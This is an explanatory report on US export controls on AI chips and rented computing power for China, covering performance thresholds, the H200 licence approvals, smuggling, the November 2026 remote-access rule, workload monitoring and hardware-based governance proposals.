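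The FREAK attack, announced in March 2015, exploited browsers that accepted an export-grade RSA key they had not requested. Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key. Logjam, announced in May, attacked Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret. Adrian and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparation for that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

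The percentages measure exposure and do not show that anyone stole data this way. An attacker needed a position on the network, and FREAK also required a faulty browser. Still, American sites and visitors were among those exposed, even though the export rules were never meant to weaken Americans' encryption. Unlike a forgotten speed limit in an old GPS receiver, which does a motorist no harm, forgotten export ciphers left ordinary web users open to attack 15 years after the US government stopped requiring them.

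## AI chips for China: thresholds and approved customers

In October 2022 the United States went back to licensing computing power by speed, this time for the chips that train and run AI models. Chip firms responded by designing weaker versions for China, as software firms had once shipped 40-bit encryption abroad. Officials tightened the limits a year later. In January 2026 they began considering case by case which Chinese companies could buy much faster chips.

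The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the first rule by alleging that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, improve radar and jamming, and run calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The bureau had already put 28 Chinese organisations involved in such work on its Entity List. But China was removing the barriers between civilian firms and the arms industry, under a policy known as military-civil fusion, which made it harder to tell which goods were for military users. The new rule therefore covered every buyer in China. Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

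### The 2022 limits and the A800

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. One of them concerned arithmetic:

Processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

AI chips can work with long, precise numbers or with short, rough ones, and they process the short ones faster. Multiplying the speed by the number of bits puts both on the same scale. In the bureau's example, a chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second and one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second both score 4,800, which was the limit. The bureau took the speeds from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. It later renamed this score total processing performance.

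The other limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the links between a chip and other chips. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave expensive processors idle. Video game chips need fast links much less, so this condition presumably kept the rule from covering them.

Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 times 16), and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made the A800, which had the same processor but links of only 400 gigabytes a second. Adding the ordinary connection to the rest of the computer brings the total to 464, well under the limit for links. The H800 was a similar version of the faster H100. It scored about 15,800 for arithmetic, more than three times the arithmetic limit, but Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence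 because its links were slower.

Good engineers could work around the slow links between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers arranged the calculations so that the chips exchanged less data and kept computing while they exchanged it.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on links, as National Law Review explains, and added a measure of how much performance a manufacturer packs into each square millimetre of silicon:

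Performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in mm²

Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, gives the new thresholds. Combined, they mean that a chip designed for data centres needs a licence if any of these is true:

- its total processing performance is at least 4,800
- its total processing performance is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6
- its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2

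According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the density threshold was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer cut an H100 into seven equal chips, each would score about 2,260, below 2,400. But each would also have a seventh of the area, so its density would still be about 19 and it would need a licence.

The table applies both rules to Nvidia's main chips, using the company's published speeds and approximate chip areas.

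| Chip | Processing performance | Links (GB/s) | Density | Licence under 2022 limits? | Under 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the new limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a performance score of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Chips that score above 1,600 must also have a density below 3.2 to avoid needing a licence. The H20 meets this requirement because it is large, at roughly 814 square millimetres. A chip with the same performance but smaller than 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence.

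The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so it is poorly suited to training large models. But it reads its memory faster than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second against 3,350. A model repeatedly fetches its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed once the model is trained. The 2023 limits therefore made it much harder to train models than to use them. But an army that wants help with translation or supply planning mostly needs to use models, and it can get trained ones from civilian developers. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 as well, then let sales resume that summer in return for a share of the revenue.

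Some of the lost benefit came from confusion about the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) summarises a comment that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version, and that other firms would refuse lawful sales out of caution. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation. It also left certain high-end gaming chips outside the control.

### The conditions for selling an H200

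On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

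AMD's MI325X, the fastest chip the bureau names as eligible, scores about 20,900 and reads its memory at about 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set the limits just above them, as they had with eight-processor computers in 2000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well above the limits.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet these main conditions:

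| Condition | What the exporter must supply |
|---|---|
| Customer identification | The buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries |
| Security | A description of the buyer's physical security, and assurances against unauthorised remote access |
| Testing in the United States | Confirmation from an independent American laboratory, which tests a sample from each shipment |
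| Volume | Evidence that China's share will not exceed half of American sales of the same chip |
| No military end use | Confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no company on the Entity List is involved |

The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. This requirement protects American buyers and does not address how the chips are used in China.

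Testing is the easiest condition to verify. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale and must confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states, so officials no longer have to rely on the manufacturer's specifications. But few people accuse Nvidia of understating its chips' speed, and testing in the United States can't show what a Chinese customer will run on them.

Because of the testing requirement, H200 chips, which a Taiwanese company manufactures, have to enter the United States before they go to China, and the US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that chips sent to China directly from other countries still face a presumption of denial.

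The volume limit is based on cumulative shipments. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by the day it applied, its exports to China could not exceed the equivalent of 500,000. American sales are counted from the chip's first day on the market, so China's allowance grows as the chip gets older. The limit caps how much computing power China gains but does not affect who in China uses it.

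A more ambitious security assurance covers models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power must not pass these models on to any user the application didn't disclose, or let military users reach them remotely. This is sensible, because a trained model may be more useful to an army than the chips are. But a model is a file that someone can copy without moving any chips, so an inspector who checked only the hardware would find nothing wrong. The bureau says it will "routinely confirm" exporters' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it makes very few checks before shipment.

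### The licences released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records of how the bureau had used the new policy, alongside *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3,444,160 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the bureau approved 879,868, or about a quarter.

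EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down most of the approvals by buyer. The last row gives the remainder.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
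| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Other approvals | | | 307,868 |

The figure of 75,000 appears seven times, which suggests that officials capped each supplier's sales to each customer. If so, DiDi, a ride-hailing company, had the same ceiling as Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers. That would be an odd result for a review that weighed each buyer's risk separately.

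Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, together received approval for about 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former American official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. His criticism is somewhat weaker because the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after the Commerce Department had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent, however, had been on the list since January 2025.

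Unlike the Entity List, the Pentagon's list mainly restricts whom the Pentagon itself may do business with, and it doesn't prohibit exports. A company can be on it for links to military-civil fusion even if it doesn't make weapons. The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List but does not mention the Pentagon's list, so the bureau could approve Alibaba without breaking its own rule.

The Commerce Department replied that its approach was based on the January rule and its additional security requirements. A spokesperson for the bureau said several agencies took part in the decisions. Nvidia said the approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The stock analyst Stacy Rasgon thought that approving one chip in four did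 not look careless. But three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

The released records cover only approvals, which officials had marked "Approved, not shipped" as of 11 May, although McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China". Kessler told Congress in July that very few chips had gone to China. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

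At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Reuters has also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia's reported sales are far too small to account for that many chips, so either most of them were unsold stock or the estimate is too high. Either way, Beijing seems to have done more than Washington to limit deliveries.

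### Military buyers and smugglers

The best public evidence that the Chinese armed forces want these chips comes from their own purchasing notices. In 2022, researchers at CSET identified 97 AI chips in military purchase records from 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. A Reuters review of tender documents, published in January 2024, found that military bodies, state laboratories and universities kept buying restricted Nvidia chips after the 2022 rule. The Harbin Institute of Technology, already on the Entity List for its military work, bought six A100s in May 2023 to train a model.

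These purchases were small, but they come from tenders that China chose to publish, and a secret programme could use far more chips. The records are good evidence of demand, but they seldom reveal how well the resulting system worked, so they are poor evidence of military uplift. Six chips would be enough for the kind of small model that Gupta and Reddie describe in Ukrainian drones, and a limit on national totals would not stop a laboratory from obtaining that many.

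Smugglers have supplied much larger quantities. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, probably around 5,000 chips. The smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and declared the chips as ordinary computer parts. The total number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

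Licensed sales carry a similar risk if the customer named in the application is a front for another buyer. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, described as suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found that they had empty offices and links to sanctioned companies. Mast did not say that the bureau had approved chips for them. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. A rating that is the same for BYD and for a firm with an empty office does not help officials identify the riskier customer.

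### The case for tighter control

The strongest evidence for tighter control concerns computing power. A single approval for 75,000 H200s would give the buyer about 37 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, each with the same arithmetic speed and faster links. Together, the approvals amount to six times the middle estimate for a year of smuggling. If the chips were delivered, licensing would affect China's total computing power far more than smuggling does. Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 in January to advance a bill to restrict such exports, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

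The Justice Department described smuggled chips as "integral to modern military applications" on the same day that Trump announced the H200 sales. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, two senior Democrats, quoted the phrase to the Commerce Department in a letter that Meeks' office released with *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. But the phrase is a prosecutor's assertion, and the government has published no example of a Chinese weapon that works better because of an H200.

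A smaller national supply might also not mean fewer chips for the military. Suppose the Chinese military wanted 10,000 chips, and the United States cut its approvals from about 880,000 to 88,000. If Beijing put the military first, as Soviet planners did, the military would still get its 10,000. The entire cut would fall on civilian users, who would get 78,000 chips instead of 870,000.

A tighter limit could still hurt China's military indirectly. If Chinese companies have fewer chips, they train weaker general-purpose models or train them later, and the military has less capable models to adapt. This is probably the best argument for strict limits, and Western controls did delay some Soviet projects by years. But the limit would work by making China's civilian AI worse, so it would not separate civilian from military use.

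### The case for selling more

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, has argued that selling advanced chips discourages Chinese rivals such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called this a "fantasy" in testimony reported in BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

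Beijing's behaviour supports part of Sacks's argument. It has held back imports of a chip that Chinese companies want, apparently because it thinks that buying American chips would slow the growth of China's own chip industry. For the same reason, the policy of making China dependent on American chips may not work. Beijing can refuse them, and the offer has not stopped it from backing Chinese chipmakers.

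The applications are also a problem for this side's argument. Chinese companies probably would not have sought 3.4 million foreign chips if domestic ones met their needs. If there is a shortage, most of the American chips would add to China's computing power instead of taking sales from Huawei, at least until Chinese production catches up. The American chips would also bring large civilian benefits, since many approved buyers run consumer businesses such as video apps and taxis.

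Some supporters of the sales hope that dependence on American chips would give Washington influence over how China uses them. The nuclear trade is a partial precedent, because the fear of losing reactor fuel helped persuade Taiwan to give up its weapons programme. But a reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip keeps working for years after the last delivery. A supplier that stops selling chips can't switch off those it has already sold, though it can prevent the customer from expanding and, over time, make it fall behind. No one has produced evidence that the sales have restrained any Chinese military project.

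### The case for judging by user

The January rule is a compromise between these positions. It depends on officials being able to let BYD use the chips to design cars and Kuaishou use them to recommend videos, while keeping them from the army. If officials can do this, both the loss to civilians and the military uplift are small.

Lists of users block the most obvious military buyers, but officials have never treated the Entity List as a complete ban. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that between 2018 and 2023 the bureau reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese parties on the list and approved 2,641, or 67% by number but only 38% by value, so officials were stricter about large deals. The licences cover all kinds of goods, many of them harmless, and the figures don't cover what the buyers did with the goods.

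The list is also easy to avoid if nobody keeps it up to date. In 2025 the bureau extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 under a trade agreement with China. Legis1, a news service that follows Congress, reports that the government once went eight months without adding any names, which is much longer than it takes to open a front company.

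Judging chip sales by user should work best when the buyer is also the user. BYD's order for 4,000 chips is a fairly simple case. BYD is on the Pentagon's list, but an official could compare the order with a carmaker's needs, as the Pentagon once compared Soviet orders with their stated purpose. Moving the chips to a weapons laboratory would clearly breach the licence.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are much harder to judge. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims false, and the newspaper could not verify them. Even if the memo is wrong, all three companies rent computing power to large numbers of customers. Officials can confirm that Alibaba does real civilian work and still not know whether one of its customers is a shell company for a missile institute.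 Use from abroad raises the same problem. The January rule leaves most of the customer screening to Alibaba, which would have to report its customers to a foreign government and sometimes turn away China's armed forces.

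## Rented computing power: controlling the workload

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's fastest chips can rent them in Japan or Malaysia. Its engineers log in from Beijing, send the data centre a program and some data, and download the results, including any model they have trained. Licensing officials examine sales and shipments of chips, but in this arrangement no chips go to China.

For years, American policy allowed a foreign data centre to rent advanced chips to a Chinese customer without a licence, even if the data centre had needed one to receive the chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

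Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, an article on a technology vendor's blog, describes a three-year contract worth more than $1.2 billion under which Tencent rents 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips near Osaka. The B200 is too fast for Tencent to buy under the January 2026 sales policy.

Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. Even the lower figure is about three-quarters of the number of chips Washington approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. The range is wide because cloud providers don't publish the figure or, as far as the author knows, share it with the US government. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency began to map the rentals in August 2026, after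 the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, it uses the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for artificial intelligence, but it covers ordinary AI chips.

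The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this before.

The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Iran. A data centre that starts supplying such a company later also needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a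 licence or risk losing access to American chips. Officials will review applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, added up over all the chips supplied. The bureau uses the same score for single chips. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, so the Osaka contract is roughly 45 times the threshold.

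The threshold is low enough to catch most attempts to train a leading model, but a customer willing to wait could still do a lot of training below it. With 759 chips instead of 2,048, DeepSeek would have needed about five months instead of two to train its V3 model.

Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training one. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H100s can hold the model and leave memory for the computation, so 759 could run 47 copies at once. Anyone can download V3, so the rule, like the 2023 chip limits, does more to slow the training of new models than to stop an army from using existing ones.

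The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A customer could rent 700 chips from each of three unrelated firms and divide one training run among them. This would not obviously make the sites linked, and the firms might not know about one another.

### Due diligence and the five added countries

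Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This can be difficult even when nobody is lying. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that earlier guidance, which used the same wording, left unclear whether a company could have more than one ultimate parent. It may therefore be unclear whether a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and an Emirati firm needs a licence.

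Nvidia has reportedly set a cruder test, telling cloud companies that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider with 100,000 H100s could then earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers. If revenue matched chip use, those customers would be using 49,000 chips, about 65 times the rule's threshold.

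The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. For example, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reports suspicions that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China.

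Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if exporters report the shipments. An American cloud company can expand in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian hospital group that wants its own advanced chips must apply for one. The hospital group could still get computing power by renting it from the American company, but it would lose some independence and perhaps some money.

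Chinese AI developers are losing more. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next model. Moonshot AI, maker of the Kimi models, warned that its major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. Tencent is considering giving Chinese suppliers up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals.

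These reports came within two weeks of the rule, and the bureau may still license some of the rentals. But any delay would mostly affect civilians, including people outside China who use the companies' open-weight models.

### The exemption for recommender systems

One part of the rule is meant to separate civilian from military use by what the chips compute. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", "such as those used by online retailers or social media companies", because the bureau believes these functions "do not pose the same national security threat". A recommender system predicts which products, videos or posts a person will want and ranks them. ByteDance would therefore not need a licence to rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to choose videos for its users, but it would need one to train a chatbot there on the same scale.

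The exemption preserves a large civilian benefit, because hundreds of millions of people use these services, and it probably provides little direct help with weapons. But the bureau describes the exempt systems by their purpose, and a system that ranks videos for a viewer could, with different data, rank intelligence reports for an analyst. The word "commercial" formally excludes the second use, but the calculations would look much the same.

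The rule also lists "weaponized disinformation" among the threats it is meant to reduce. A social network's recommender determines what users see, which was one reason Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner an ultimatum to sell in 2024. Whoever runs the recommender could use it to spread propaganda without changing the computing pattern visible from outside.

Recommender systems are also becoming more like language models. Older ones mainly looked up stored numbers for each user and product and combined them with a fairly small calculation. In 2024, Meta's engineers reported a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters. In 2025, the Chinese video company Kuaishou described OneRec, which generates a list of videos one after another, much as a language model generates words. An operator who learned to recognise the older kind could easily mistake the newer ones for language models, or language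 models for them.

A customer could also start with a genuine recommender and add something else later. Suppose a video company rents 10,000 chips as fast as the H100, and half of them are idle for eight hours a night while its viewers sleep. That leaves 40,000 chip-hours unused each night. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, so the company could do the same amount of work in about 70 nights.

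The data centre would then need a licence, because the rule covers changes of use after the chips arrive. The operator would first have to notice the change, and it can't deliberately avoid finding out, since the export rules treat that as knowledge. But heavy use of the chips at night would be weak evidence of a change, because an honest video company might use quiet hours to retrain its recommender on the day's clicks.

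### What an operator can observe

A data centre operator has a good deal of information about its customers without reading their data. It needs some of this information for billing and some to keep the machines running.

| What the operator observes | What it can indicate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity and owners | A parent company in an embargoed country | Front companies and customers who resell access |
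| Number and type of chips | Whether the rental exceeds the threshold | Chips the customer rents elsewhere |
| Length and timing of use | A training run that lasts for weeks | A run the customer splits into shorter ones |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one job | The purpose of the job |
| Power use and chip activity | Which familiar kind of program is running | Unfamiliar or disguised programs |

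Training a large language model produces a fairly distinctive pattern. Thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start the next step, so their power use rises and falls in unison for weeks. A recommender serving customers answers many small, separate requests, and their number varies with viewers' daily routines. The difference is less clear when a company is training a recommender, because that also keeps many chips busy and exchanging a lot of data.

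An outside auditor would want to check these observations without relying on the operator. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. This protects the customer's secrets but makes the method nearly useless for the exemption, because a chip that is ranking videos is also in use.

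Published tests suggest that operators can identify familiar programs from indirect measurements. Copos and Peisert, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2020), measured the electricity use of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran various scientific programs. They detected particular programs with precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of actual runs that were detected) of up to 95%.

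In an experiment closer to the present problem, researchers at MIT recorded the power use, temperature, memory use and activity of chips in the university's computing centre while people trained more than two dozen neural network designs. Weiss and colleagues reported in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning* (2022) that their best classifiers identified the design correctly from these recordings more than 95% of the time.

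These results are impressive, but the conditions were easy. The MIT classifiers were trained on labelled examples of every design they had to identify, which included image and language models but no recommender systems. The people training the networks were not trying to hide anything. A customer who wanted to disguise a language model could add useless calculations, slow the chips down or run a real recommender alongside it. Each tactic wastes computing power the customer has paid for, so monitoring could make cheating more expensive even if it didn't reliably detect it.

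An operator could learn more by combining several kinds of evidence. It could check whether a video company has enough viewers to need 10,000 chips, and whether its chip use rises and falls each day with traffic to its app. To fool both checks, a customer would need a real recommender business of about the right size. ByteDance and Kuaishou have one, so the checks would work better against shell companies than against the largest customers.

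Oversight is also easier when the chips are outside China. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the American think tank IAPS, concludes that nobody can feasibly control who uses chips inside China or what for. A data centre in Malaysia is easier for American officials to visit, and its owner has more to lose if Nvidia stops supplying it. But the owner also earns money from the customer it is supposed to monitor.

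### Chips that report their location or limit their connections

Some proposals would put part of the control in the chip itself. The most advanced of them checks where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the chip can't be farther away than:

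Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

Each thousandth of a second of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 thousandths of a second, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A reply from southern China, about 2,000 kilometres away, would take at least 20 thousandths. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the chip can seem nearer than it is only if someone extracts the key.

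By December 2025 Nvidia had built software of this kind, according to Reuters, and planned to offer it first for its Blackwell chips. Installation was optional, so smugglers would presumably not install it. Members of Congress had introduced a bill that May to require location checks on advanced chips.

A compulsory location check would help against the kind of smuggling that worries the bureau in Singapore and Malaysia. It would do nothing about rentals like Tencent's near Osaka, because those chips are where their owner says they are.

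A second group of proposals would limit how chips work together. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND Corporation, 2024) discusses a "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. A customer could run a trained model on such a group but would struggle to join thousands of chips for a large training run. This might suit the exemption, because a trained recommender can often serve customers from small groups. But training a large recommender needs fast links between many chips, so a strict limit would block some of the use the exemption protects.

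The fixed set is still a design, much further from use than location checks, and it would apply only to newly made chips. Better software also weakens it. DeepSeek worked around the 2022 limit on links between chips, which relied on the same idea. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small language model on eight separate groups of chips that exchanged 500 times less data than usual. If this works as well for the largest models, slow links between groups will be a much smaller obstacle.

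### Monitoring and secrecy

More information about rented chips would make the exemption easier to enforce, but someone would then hold it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the signals that show whether someone is complying also reveal secrets, so better monitoring can make agreement harder. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size.

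To check such declarations, inspectors would need to know how many chips each side has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. This information could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even simple reports, collected over time, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. AI makes the problem worse, because inspectors can use the software that detects a hidden training run to draw conclusions about everything else in the data, including data they stored years earlier.

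Daley thinks this leads to a vicious circle. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Vaynman and Volpe described the same tension in inspections of dual-use technology, but in Daley's account better monitoring equipment can make it worse.

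The argument is weaker for a commercial rental than for a treaty between rivals. A Chinese video company that rents chips in Malaysia already accepts that the operator knows how many it uses and when. It can also decline the arrangement and use Chinese chips, whereas a country's armed forces can't so easily move all their secrets out of an inspector's reach.

But the secrets are still valuable. Since 2020, China has restricted the export of technology for personalised recommendations, a measure widely seen as aimed at a sale of TikTok. Beijing may therefore not let ByteDance show its code to an auditor who wants to confirm that the code is a recommender.

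The best reply to Daley is that a company can sometimes prove one fact without revealing much else. Some of Nvidia's chips can already produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, identified by a short digital fingerprint. An auditor both sides trust could examine the recommender's code once, in China if necessary, and record its fingerprint. After that, the chips in Malaysia would report only whether they were running the approved code.

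This would work well for a program that seldom changes. Engineers at a large video company change theirs constantly, so the auditor would have to approve each new version or certify a smaller part of the program that stays the same. The fingerprint also identifies only the code. If the approved program uses a design such as OneRec, the company might be able to train it on text instead of viewing histories, so the auditor would also need evidence about the data.

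Shavit proposed a way to provide some of that evidence in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later have to show which data and calculations led from one fingerprint to the next, and the inspector would repeat a sample of those calculations on a trusted computer. That computer could sit in a room both sides control, so the data would never leave the room.

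A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, would disclose even less, but producing one is slow. In 2024 one such system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove that a language model of 13 billion parameters had correctly done a single calculation that normally takes a fraction of a second. Newer systems may be much faster, but a recommender answers millions of requests a day, so an auditor could probably check only a small random sample.

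Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a particular check reveals, and mentions recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks. It is not known whether the methods would still protect information from a hostile government that could combine the results with its own intelligence.

They also can't determine how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could estimate how many small explosions would go undetected under each proposal, but not how many were tolerable. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspections.

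## The June 2026 licence order for two Anthropic models

Controls on chips and rented computers mainly slow the training of new models. A government has to control the model itself to keep a foreign army from using one that already exists. The United States issued a rule in January 2025 that covered copies of the most advanced models, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it restricted the use of two models made by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic withdrew both worldwide, one for two weeks and the other for almost three weeks.

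### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last days in office. Most of it concerned chips. According to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025), exporters would have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any country outside a group of 18 allies, with some exceptions. The rule also put model weights (a model's trained parameters) under export control for the first time.

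The rule covered weights that the developer had kept private, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. About 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would need three months to perform that many operations. DeepSeek's V3 used roughly 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, a thirtieth of the threshold, so the rule would not have covered a model like it even if an American company had built it and kept the weights private.

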